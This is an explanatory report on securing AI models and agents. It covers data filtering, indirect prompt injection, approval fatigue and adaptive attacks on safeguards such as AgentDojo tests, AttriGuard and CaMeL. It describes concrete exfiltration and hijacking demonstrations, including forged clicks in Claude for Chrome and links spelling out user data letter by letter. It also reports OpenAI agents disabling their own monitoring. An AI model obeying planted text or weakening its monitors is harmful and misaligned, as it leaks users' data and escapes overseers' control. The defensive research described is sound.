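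The models answered biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are harmless themselves. Without a list of options to choose from, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no measurable loss.

The researchers then trained the models further on the missing subject, as an attacker could after downloading an open-weight model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Circuit Breakers, by contrast, quickly stopped working even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia articles.

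This attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power would not stop a determined attacker. The text could be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, and its creators had spent more than $200,000 on the collection and its accompanying tests. Genuinely dangerous material would probably require more expertise.

Filtering didn't stop the models from finding an answer in a passage they were given. Circuit Breakers helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both a supplied passage and further training. An attacker who can find the right passage needs the model less, though the model could still help explain or apply it.

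The experiments used small models and multiple-choice tests, so they don't show whether a much stronger model could work out the missing facts from the rest of its knowledge. Removing whole documents can also discard useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead, and reports that most leading developers already do some basic filtering.

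O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best for precise facts that appear in few documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn without specialised knowledge.

### Why Kimi kept most of its hacking ability

Hacking is harder to remove because it draws on ordinary programming skills. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing security-related material from parts of its training to limit misuse. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's test of the effect, which gave the model three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The released version succeeded on 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material left in.

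Removing the security material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still succeeded 81 percent of the time. The earlier Kimi K3 had succeeded only 33.3 percent of the time (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the removal, the new model gained 57.2 points over K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. Unless Moonshot missed a lot of security material, most of the improvement must have come from general training, particularly in coding.

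The timing of the filtering may also have mattered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the documents that were filtered out. Filtering from the start might have lowered Kimi's score further, but it couldn't remove the programming skills that hacking relies on without making the model a worse programmer.

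Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what the most capable public models could already do, which is a more modest goal than preventing hacking. It reported that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been available for at least three months. But filters and account bans also protect those closed models.

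## What changes when the target is an AI agent with many tools?

A spam filter only scores messages, so the worst outcome is a wrong score. An AI agent uses the messages it reads to decide what to do next, and it receives them in the same stream of text as its instructions, so a message can influence its actions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. They are indirect because the attacker never has to prompt the model themselves.

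Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that could read the web page a user had open. Instructions on the page changed the assistant's behaviour even when the user couldn't see them. Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the details. A more capable agent can therefore be more useful to an attacker who gains control of it.

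An agent can't ignore every instruction in outside text. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, gives the example of a website that emails the user a one-time login code and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a confirmation page. The agent has to follow that instruction to log in, but a fake site could use the same instruction to steal the code.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

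### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the unread mail, find any documents people have requested and reply to them.

1. The agent loads its tools, each with a name and a description. Hostile text can enter here if an outsider wrote a description.
2. The agent reads the unread mail. This is the easiest place for hostile text to enter, because anyone who knows the address can send a message.
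3. The agent searches the user's files and copies private data into the text it is working with. Hostile text can enter here too, in a document that someone else shared.
4. The agent sends the replies. This is where the damage leaves, if a reply carries a private file to the wrong person.

Now suppose a stranger writes to ask for the user's tax returns and claims that the user has already agreed. If the agent acts on this claim, it finds the returns in the third step and sends them in the fourth. Reading mail, searching files and attaching documents are all part of its job, so a safeguard that checks each step separately may not block any of them.

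Other agents have more entry points. *CAGE* (2026) lists emails, web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, tool descriptions and messages from other agents.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) analyses a similar email assistant and identifies three places to break the chain. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. In the task above, the agent would ignore new customers under the first option and couldn't find the documents under the second. The third keeps the agent mostly useful, but it depends on a list of trusted recipients or on a person who reads the drafts carefully.

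### The agent beside the spam filter and the fraud model

| | Spam filter | Fraud model | AI agent | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hostile input | Gets a wrong score | Gets a wrong score | Can redirect the agent's actions | Attacker |
| Who can attempt an attack | Anyone with an email address | Anyone with stolen card details | Anyone who can write something the agent reads | Attacker |
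| Other routes to the same result | New wording, pictures | Another shop, the magnetic stripe | Another tool | Attacker |
| Cost of one miss | Usually an unwanted message | One payment, often refundable | Possibly a leak or deletion that nobody can reverse | Attacker |
| What the attacker learns from a failure | Whether a test message arrived | Whether the bank declined the payment | Often nothing | Defender |
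| What the owner can take away | Little, since strangers must be able to write | Little, since customers must be able to pay | Any tool the task doesn't need | Defender |

### Several tools for one effect

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can steal data from commercial assistants that have all three. Vendors have usually responded by closing the route through which the data left, but this can leave other routes open. An agent that can't send email may still be able to request a web page, load an image or give the user a link to click. An image's web address, for example, can contain stolen text, and loading the image sends that text to the attacker's server.

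Blocking tools by name also fails when an attack misuses a tool the task requires. *ToolFence* contrasts two attacks. In the first, a user asks for a summary of a workplace chat, and a hostile message tells the agent to find a private document and send it to an outside address. A permission system can stop this fairly easily because summarising a chat doesn't require a file-search tool. In the second, the user wants to make a payment, and the hostile text changes only the account number. The agent still calls the right tool, so the safeguard has to check where the account number came from.

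Each additional tool also adds a chance that somebody has set its permissions wrongly. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, studied tools that come with a manifest, which declares what a tool may read and where its output may go. One wrong manifest can be enough to let confidential data out. If M tools read confidential data, and each of their manifests is wrong with probability p independently of the others, the chance of at least one opening follows the formula for repeated attempts:

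1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

In Karunanithi's simulations, each manifest blocked 92 percent of individual attacks (p was 8 percent), and about 30 percent of the tools read confidential data. A set of ten tools had three that read confidential data, and a 22 percent chance that at least one of their manifests left an opening. In a set of 200 tools, 60 read confidential data and the chance rose to 99 percent. The two sets would look equally secure in a test that reported only the share of individual attacks blocked.

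Real errors are less independent. Karunanithi had fifteen language models write manifests and found that a model that was too permissive with one tool tended to be too permissive with others. With that much clustering, the chance of an opening in a set of 200 tools falls to about 35 percent. On 114 real tools, the models' manifests blocked 89 percent of attacks, but nine of the fifteen models left at least one opening. An attacker would still have to find an opening and get the agent to use it.

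### When one success is enough

An agent that follows even one planted instruction in fifty may be too dangerous to use, because the damage depends on which instruction it follows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm by coding agents from 0 to 10. Reversibly overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A backup may restore the database, but the company can't undo the leak.

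A successful injection can also spread. Greshake and colleagues warned that an email assistant could forward the hostile text to other people, whose assistants would then read it. Unlike ordinary spam, which can't do much unless a person acts on it, the text could spread without anyone deciding to pass it on.

### Advantages for the defender

Unlike a spammer with a test account, an attacker who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually sees no reply, so they can't tell whether the agent ignored the text, a filter removed it, or the agent never read it. They learn slowly unless the text can make the agent send a signal, such as a request to the attacker's website. Closing the routes out of the system therefore keeps both feedback and data from the attacker.

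Attackers can get around this by practising on their own copy of the product or on a similar model, even one from another company. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test coding agents, developed its attacks against one Claude model and then tried them on other models. Almost none succeeded against newer Claude models, but nearly a fifth of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without its permission checks.

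The agent's operator can record everything the agent reads and every tool it calls. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may expose an attack before it succeeds. The operator will see those failures only if the attacker practises on the system the operator is monitoring. Someone also has to notice what the record contains, which is less likely for leaked files than for a strange payment that a cardholder may spot on a statement.

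Monitoring may also come too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it did earlier. Operators can reduce this problem by delaying actions or making them reversible. A mail tool could hold each message for ten minutes, and a file tool could move deleted files to a folder from which the user can restore them. Delays annoy users who need a quick reply, so they make most sense for actions that nobody can reverse.

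Operators can also withdraw permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that tool access be narrow, temporary, auditable and revocable. For example, an agent could have permission to search one folder and lose that access when its task ends.

Ordinary code can enforce some of these limits. If the program that sends mail rejects every address outside the company, an attacker can't change that by rewording the planted text. For this reason, Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, proposes placing the authority to act outside the model.

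### Why approval weakens as requests multiply

Many agents ask for the user's permission before taking certain actions. This works only if the user considers each request, and an agent that runs for hours may make hundreds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The habit is easy to form because most requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99.9 percent of the time. Reading 300 requests carefully would also take an hour and 40 minutes at 20 seconds each, which may be more time than the agent saves.

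Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, although they may often want the work done differently rather than see a danger.

Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why so few testers refused early on.

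The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew they were in a study, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but the test was static, and the check is also an added safeguard that attackers can study.

Some users stop reviewing requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Many users have also written standing rules that allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the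 files. A request to run a program called "setup.py", for example, looks routine whatever the program contains. These reports illustrate how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

People do better when there are fewer requests and the wording is plain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately blocked about 60 percent of those seven. But more than a third of the requests they saw deserved a refusal, which probably made them more alert than someone who sees one dangerous request in a thousand.

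Yan had another group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money. Each rule was to always allow the action, always ask about it or never allow it. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions, though the groups differed in several ways and the study can't isolate the cause.

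Better approval requests might help. The survey of language model vulnerabilities recommends showing the user the recipients and the attachment before an agent sends an email, instead of just asking whether to continue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend showing whether the user can undo an action, and they warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, a user who refuses to let the agent email a file may soon have to refuse an upload of the same file.

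The agent itself can adapt to get around a safeguard if it treats the safeguard as an obstacle to its task. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during routine work.

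## How have safeguards for AI agents fared against attackers who adapt?

Researchers build imitation inboxes, bank accounts and calendars to test whether agents obey hostile text, because they can't plant it in strangers' inboxes. AgentDojo, one of the most common sets of these imitations, supplied the office tasks that Nasr and colleagues used.

### How AgentDojo works

The first version of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments and pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

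| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Workplace chat | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

That makes 629 tests. In one of them, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants the agent to send money to another account. A test has three steps:

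1. The software fills the environment with invented data and puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. The agent receives the user's request and a description of each tool, and works until it stops calling tools.
3. Ordinary code compares the environment before and after. One check looks for the result the user wanted, and another looks for the result the attacker wanted.

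Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too.

In AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, the best models of 2024 completed less than 66 percent of user tasks when nobody attacked them. Attacks achieved their goal in less than 25 percent of tests against the best agents, and adding a detector cut this to 8 percent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because a weak model that obeys the planted text often fails at the attacker's task too. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can also give the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request, which helps distinguish incompetence from resistance to attack, and the current version has over 900 pairs of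 user tasks and attacker goals.

AgentDojo's designers wanted researchers to add attacks that adapt to each new safeguard. Many instead use it as a static test with a few ready-made texts, and the result depends heavily on which texts they pick. Without any safeguard, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 1.5 percent of tests when the planted text told it to disregard its earlier instructions, so a safeguard tested only on that kind of text would have had almost nothing to stop. When the text posed as a message from the user, the figure was 33 percent.

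### Attacks rebuilt for each safeguard

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to eight published safeguards, including detectors, protective prompts, paraphrasing of outside text and training on known attacks. They had white-box access to two small open-weight agents, so they could use gradients to search for extra tokens that made the planted instruction more effective.

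Zhan and colleagues changed the aim of the search for each safeguard. Against a detector, the tokens had to both steer the agent and make the detector output "harmless", much as Carlini and Wagner had combined an image classifier with its detector. Another safeguard flagged text that a language model finds improbable, which catches the gibberish that gradient searches usually produce, so they searched for fluent text instead. Against each safeguard, more than half of their attacks succeeded. An outsider attacking a commercial agent has no access to its gradients, so these rates are better evidence of the safeguards' weaknesses than of the risk to an ordinary user.

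*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tested its own commercial model with automated attackers. These attackers repeatedly rewrite a planted email until Gemini sends the user's private information, such as a passport number, to a stranger. Safeguards that had held up against attacks developed for an unprotected Gemini did much worse once the attackers could adapt to them. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind, which made it harder to hijack but not immune. Google recommends combining this training with safeguards outside the model.

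*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition to attack 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000, or about one in 30, got an agent to break a rule, for example by revealing data or making a forbidden payment. When the organisers later turned the best attacks into a test, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The competition included both planted text and messages sent directly by the user, so its totals cover jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

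### AttriGuard's second run

AttriGuard, which He, Zhu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, has done much better than other safeguards under adaptive attack. It checks whether outside material caused the agent to propose a tool call, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. Each time the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard runs the agent again on the same request and action history, but with the outside material rewritten to carry less authority. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the outside material probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks the call.

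A language model rewrites the text, keeping the facts but weakening anything that might work as an order. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into plain sentences, and changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says someone should send the report. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action is necessary for another.

AttriGuard then compares the two runs. It allows a call if the second run contains the same call with the same details. If the tool matches but the details differ, another language model checks whether the call still fits the user's request. This check lets through an email summary with slightly different wording but should block a changed account number.

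AttriGuard's second run is the reverse of MELON's, which changes the user's request and leaves the hostile text intact.

He et al. attacked AttriGuard and several other safeguards with a search adapted from Nasr et al. The attack-writing program received a description of the safeguard and a record of which calls it had blocked. The table shows attack success on 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. PromptArmor asks an ordinary language model to remove planted instructions before the agent reads the material.

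| Safeguard | Static attack | Up to 200 attempts | Up to 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 5% | 52% | 57% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | 7% |

MELON, PromptArmor and AttriGuard all had perfect scores in the static test. With 200 attempts per test, the search beat MELON in 50 of the 61 tests and AttriGuard in four. Another 300 attempts added five successes against MELON and none against AttriGuard. The successes against AttriGuard also came early, after a median of 6.5 attempts, which suggests that a few tests were easy and the search could not succeed in the rest.

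On Llama 3.3, AttriGuard let through 10 percent of attacks within 200 attempts. The next best safeguard, a specially trained model called MetaSecAlign, let through 25 percent. He et al. point out that the two could be used together, since MetaSecAlign changes the model and AttriGuard checks its actions.

Four successes in 61 tests are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 16 percent. He and colleagues also ran the attack on their own safeguard, and with image classifiers, outsiders have often found weaknesses that the inventors missed. No human attackers took part, although people had outperformed the automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues. He and colleagues don't claim that the safeguard is guaranteed to work, because the agent still reads the hostile text while it plans.

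The AttriGuard evaluation also left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 pairs. Some of these involved only misleading text and no tool call. In the others, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in outside material, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list that an attacker could edit. AttriGuard can't help there, because the user asked the agent to follow the list. People do give agents such requests, so the 7 percent applies only to users who give more specific instructions.

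The second run increased the average task time from 11 seconds to 32 with Gemini, and from 14 to 41 with Llama. Llama completed 54 percent of its ordinary tasks with AttriGuard, compared with 60 percent without it. The loss was largest in travel booking, where a task can need up to 18 tool calls and the two runs have more chances to differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

### What fifteen rounds add to one

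*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, directly measured how much further attempts help an attacker. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model plays the attacker, reads each reply from the defending model, and can change its approach over up to 15 rounds. Between 0 and 1 percent of attacks succeeded when only the first round counted, compared with 8.3 to 19.0 percent over 15 rounds.

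The defenders had no memory of earlier rounds, while the attacker remembered everything. This resembles a service that checks each request separately. It rules out the most obvious countermeasure, noticing that somebody has just tried 14 times, but it also prevents an attacker from wearing down a defender over a long conversation. A defender with memory might therefore do better or worse.

Repetition alone could explain much of the increase. If each round had a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who never adapted would have a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent rounds. An attacker with 15 rounds may also use the first to gather information, which would make the first-round figure unusually low. To isolate the effect of adaptation, an experiment would have to compare this attacker with one that makes 15 attempts without seeing any replies.

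In the benchmark, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. A company that tests its agent with a single attacking model could therefore miss more than half of the attacks that a varied group of attackers would find.

Attack success rates also varied widely between scenarios. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1 percent against GPT-5.4, a difference small enough to be chance. But in one scenario, they succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and only 7 percent against GPT-5.4. The published totals imply 15 attacks on each model per scenario, so that scenario accounts for about nine of the roughly 26 successes against Opus. An attacker who found it could succeed against Opus far more often than the average suggests.

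Developers have begun to publish figures for repeated attempts too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been 38 percent after ten and over 99 percent after a hundred. As with jailbreaks, some targets were much harder than others, so the single-attempt rate is a poor predictor of the rates for repeated attempts. The Trajectory Labs tests showed that newer Claude models have resisted better, but a single-attempt rate for them would be just as hard to interpret.

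### Holes in finished products

Researchers have also successfully attacked agents that people use every day. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four such attacks by four teams within about ten days in July 2026, ranging from a hijacked browser assistant to poisoned memory. In these demonstrations, researchers attacked their own accounts to prove that a vulnerability existed.

The browser assistant was Claude for Chrome, an extension that can read a user's email, documents and calendar. Its recent history is a small example of penetrate and patch. In late April the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts inserted by other browser extensions. In May Anthropic limited these commands to nine fixed tasks. Manifold Security then showed that another extension could still start any of the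 nine by forging a mouse click, because Claude for Chrome never checked whether a person had clicked. Three of the nine tasks read the user's mail, latest document or calendar.

The patch reduced the danger because a rogue extension could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but users who had switched on "Act without asking" didn't have that protection. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version current in July and confirmed that the vulnerability remained. The attack worked the same way whichever Claude model the user had chosen, because the mistake was in the Claude extension's ordinary code. Training a model to resist planted text doesn't help when the command arrives through a channel that the software trusts.

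A second July case involves Claude's chat assistant, which can open web pages. An attacker can plant text on a page to try to make the assistant put private data into a web address and then visit that address. Anthropic had blocked this with a fixed rule that let the assistant open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. Willison (2026), who had admired the rule, describes how Ayush Paul got around it.

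The assistant could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and text that persuaded Claude to spell out the user's details by following the links one after another. Each visit revealed one letter, which let Paul extract the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for anyone else to notice. Anthropic removed the assistant's ability to follow such links, which blocks this attack however it is worded but makes the tool less useful for browsing.

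Several demonstrations got around the user's approval. In April 2025 Invariant Labs built a tool that offered a random fact of the day and later changed its own description to redirect messages sent through WhatsApp. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) explains that the agent didn't need to ask again because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity, in which a link made ChatGPT build a new agent, connect it to the user's existing accounts and set every permission to "Never ask". The victim only had to click the link while logged in, with at least one account already connected.

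Zenity's researchers also warn against relying on approval requests in AI browsers, which act on the web with the user's logins. According to Notebookcheck, they defeated the mode in which Claude asks before acting. Automated approval also failed in a demonstration that Willison (2026) reported in August, in which Claude Code's automatic permission check let a hijacked agent start a malicious program. In a few runs, Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but the check blocked the command.

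### Planted text in everyday use

Security companies report that people are attempting the kinds of attacks that demonstrations have shown to be possible. According to SmarterArticles' summary of Check Point's July 2026 report, detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1 percent of all the prompts Check Point observed. Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

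These findings are evidence of attempted attacks, but they don't establish that anyone was harmed. A web page with instructions to send cryptocurrency does no harm until an agent with access to a wallet reads and follows them. Detections can also rise because detectors improve, more people use agents, or researchers run their own tests. The companies that publish the counts also sell protection. To establish that someone lost money, an investigator would need the agent's records as well as the hostile page.

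In February 2026, Microsoft described links that ordinary businesses use to try to plant lasting instructions in an AI assistant's memory, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 examples from 31 real companies in 14 industries.

Those companies are more like spammers than thieves. Adding an instruction to a link costs them almost nothing, and it can be profitable even if it works on only a few readers. The user may never notice that an assistant has begun to favour one supplier. The attacker also has more time with an instruction in memory than with an ordinary injection, because it can take effect weeks later in an unrelated conversation, when nobody connects the result with the link.

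The comparison with spam also suggests why well-documented losses may lag behind the demonstrations. A criminal needs many agents that read untrusted pages and can access something valuable, and the same text has to work on enough of them. The AttriGuard paper distinguishes this realistic attacker, who doesn't know the user's task and can't watch the agent, from the one in its adaptive tests, who sees everything. Success rates in adaptive tests therefore overstate the present danger to a typical user, but they are a better guide to the danger for a company or official whom someone has a reason to target.

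### Automating both sides

People wrote the attacks in the competition that Zou and colleagues studied, but a language model can now do much of that work. OpenAI uses one to attack its own products, and in December 2025 *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an automated attacker that targets the agent in the company's Atlas browser.

OpenAI trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful injections. The model can test a draft attack in a simulation that shows how the agent would reason and act, then revise the draft and test it again. In one attack it found, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email makes the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and used what it had learned from them to improve the safeguards around the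 agent.

An agent's developer has an advantage that spam filter owners never had. An outsider usually sees at most what the agent does, while OpenAI's attacker can also read the agent's reasoning and learn why an attempt failed. The developer can also make a thousand attempts before release, ahead of any outsider. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the training, and it expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will never disappear completely. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026.

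Retraining a model is slow, and only its developer can do it. The CAITLYN system (Liang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) writes new detection rules instead, and it works with agents from different companies. Fast scripts first check outside material for known patterns, and a language model then examines whatever the scripts let through.

When an attack gets past both, a slower part of CAITLYN tries to write a new rule:

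1. It collects the text of the attack, either from a user's report or by tracing suspicious behaviour, such as an unusual network connection, back to its source.
2. A language model drafts a rule, using similar past attacks and notes on which earlier rules worked.
3. A program tests the draft on stored attacks and on harmless material, and a second language model reviews it.
4. If the rule fails, the first model revises it. If it passes, CAITLYN adds it to the library.

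On known attacks, CAITLYN's advantage over other safeguards depends on the test. When five agents protected by CAITLYN each faced 250 AgentDojo attacks, none succeeded against four of the agents and 0.4 percent succeeded against the fifth, compared with 7 to 17 percent without protection. But a single language model asked to judge each text did equally well, so the AgentDojo results don't show any benefit from CAITLYN's extra components. On SafeClawBench, a harder set of attacks, CAITLYN cut the success rate from 20–33 percent to 2–6 percent, and no rival got it below 15 percent.

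In a third collection, CAITLYN wrongly flagged 13 to 19 percent of harmless conversations, compared with 3 to 10 percent for the single judge. Most of CAITLYN's protection came from the language model. The fast scripts on their own raised no false alarms but caught only 3 to 48 percent of attacks, depending on the collection.

The original library remained vulnerable to new kinds of attack, but the rules that CAITLYN generated for itself substantially lowered attack success in three agent environments. Lowd and Meek got the same benefit by retraining a spam filter on disguised messages, but their method needed a person to label thousands of examples.

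CAITLYN stores each rule as a readable script or prompt, and an attacker who obtains a copy can privately test new wordings until one gets past it. CAITLYN accepts a new rule only if it catches stored attacks, but this static test can't show that the rule will catch the next version of an attack. Scripts are easier to evade this way than prompts, which require the attacker to fool a language model and still hijack the agent. Zhan and colleagues showed that a search can do both at once, which suggests that the prompts can be evaded too.

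A fast attacker can also stay ahead of CAITLYN, which by default waits an hour between attempts to write rules and makes at most ten a day. Without this limit, an attacker could run up the owner's bill by sending a flood of new attacks. In the tests by He and colleagues, the successful attacks on PIGuard and MELON took a median of 15 attempts or fewer, which an automated attacker could make well within the hour.

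An attacker could also try to corrupt the rules, as Nelson and colleagues did when they filled spam with ordinary words. CAITLYN's check on harmless material should catch a rule that blocks everyday mail. The check offers less protection to unusual messages unlike anything in the collection, and the equivalent check for spam filters failed on such messages.

Writing rules faster helps only if the fixes reach users. According to Manifold, one line of code would make Claude for Chrome reject forged clicks. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May 2026 and Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, but the line was still missing on 14 July, eight versions later.

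## Can limits built into an agent's design do better than filters?

An attacker can reword planted text until a filter misses it, but rewording doesn't get around a built-in limit. Designers of these limits assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they arrange the rest of the system to keep a fooled model from taking forbidden actions.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can guarantee this, so they propose more limited agents that can.

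### CaMeL, step by step

The best-studied design of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025). It develops Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the agent's work between two language models. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. The other, the reader, processes untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in named variables and never passes their contents to the planner.

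Suppose a user writes, "Send the March invoice to Ana at the new address in her latest email." The planner writes a program with four steps:

1. Fetch Ana's latest email and call it *message*.
2. Have the reader find an email address in *message*, and call it *address*.
3. Fetch the March invoice and call it *invoice*.
4. Send *invoice* to *address*.

Now suppose Ana's email includes a passage she forwarded from a stranger, with planted instructions for the agent to find the user's tax returns and send them to the stranger. The planner never reads the passage, so the program contains no search for tax returns. The reader does read it and may follow the planted instructions, but it can only put the wrong value in *address*. If it puts the stranger's address there, the fourth step will send the stranger the invoice.

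CaMeL uses labels to prevent this. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and its labels, then allows or denies the call. The policy is a Python function, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. A typical policy lets a private file go only to people with permission to read it. The stranger doesn't have permission to read the invoice, so the interpreter refuses to send it.

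The same policy would block Ana's real new address, unless somebody had already added it to the list of permitted readers. Both addresses come from the same email, and the labels can't show which one is Ana's, so the user would have to confirm the right address.

### What CaMeL guarantees

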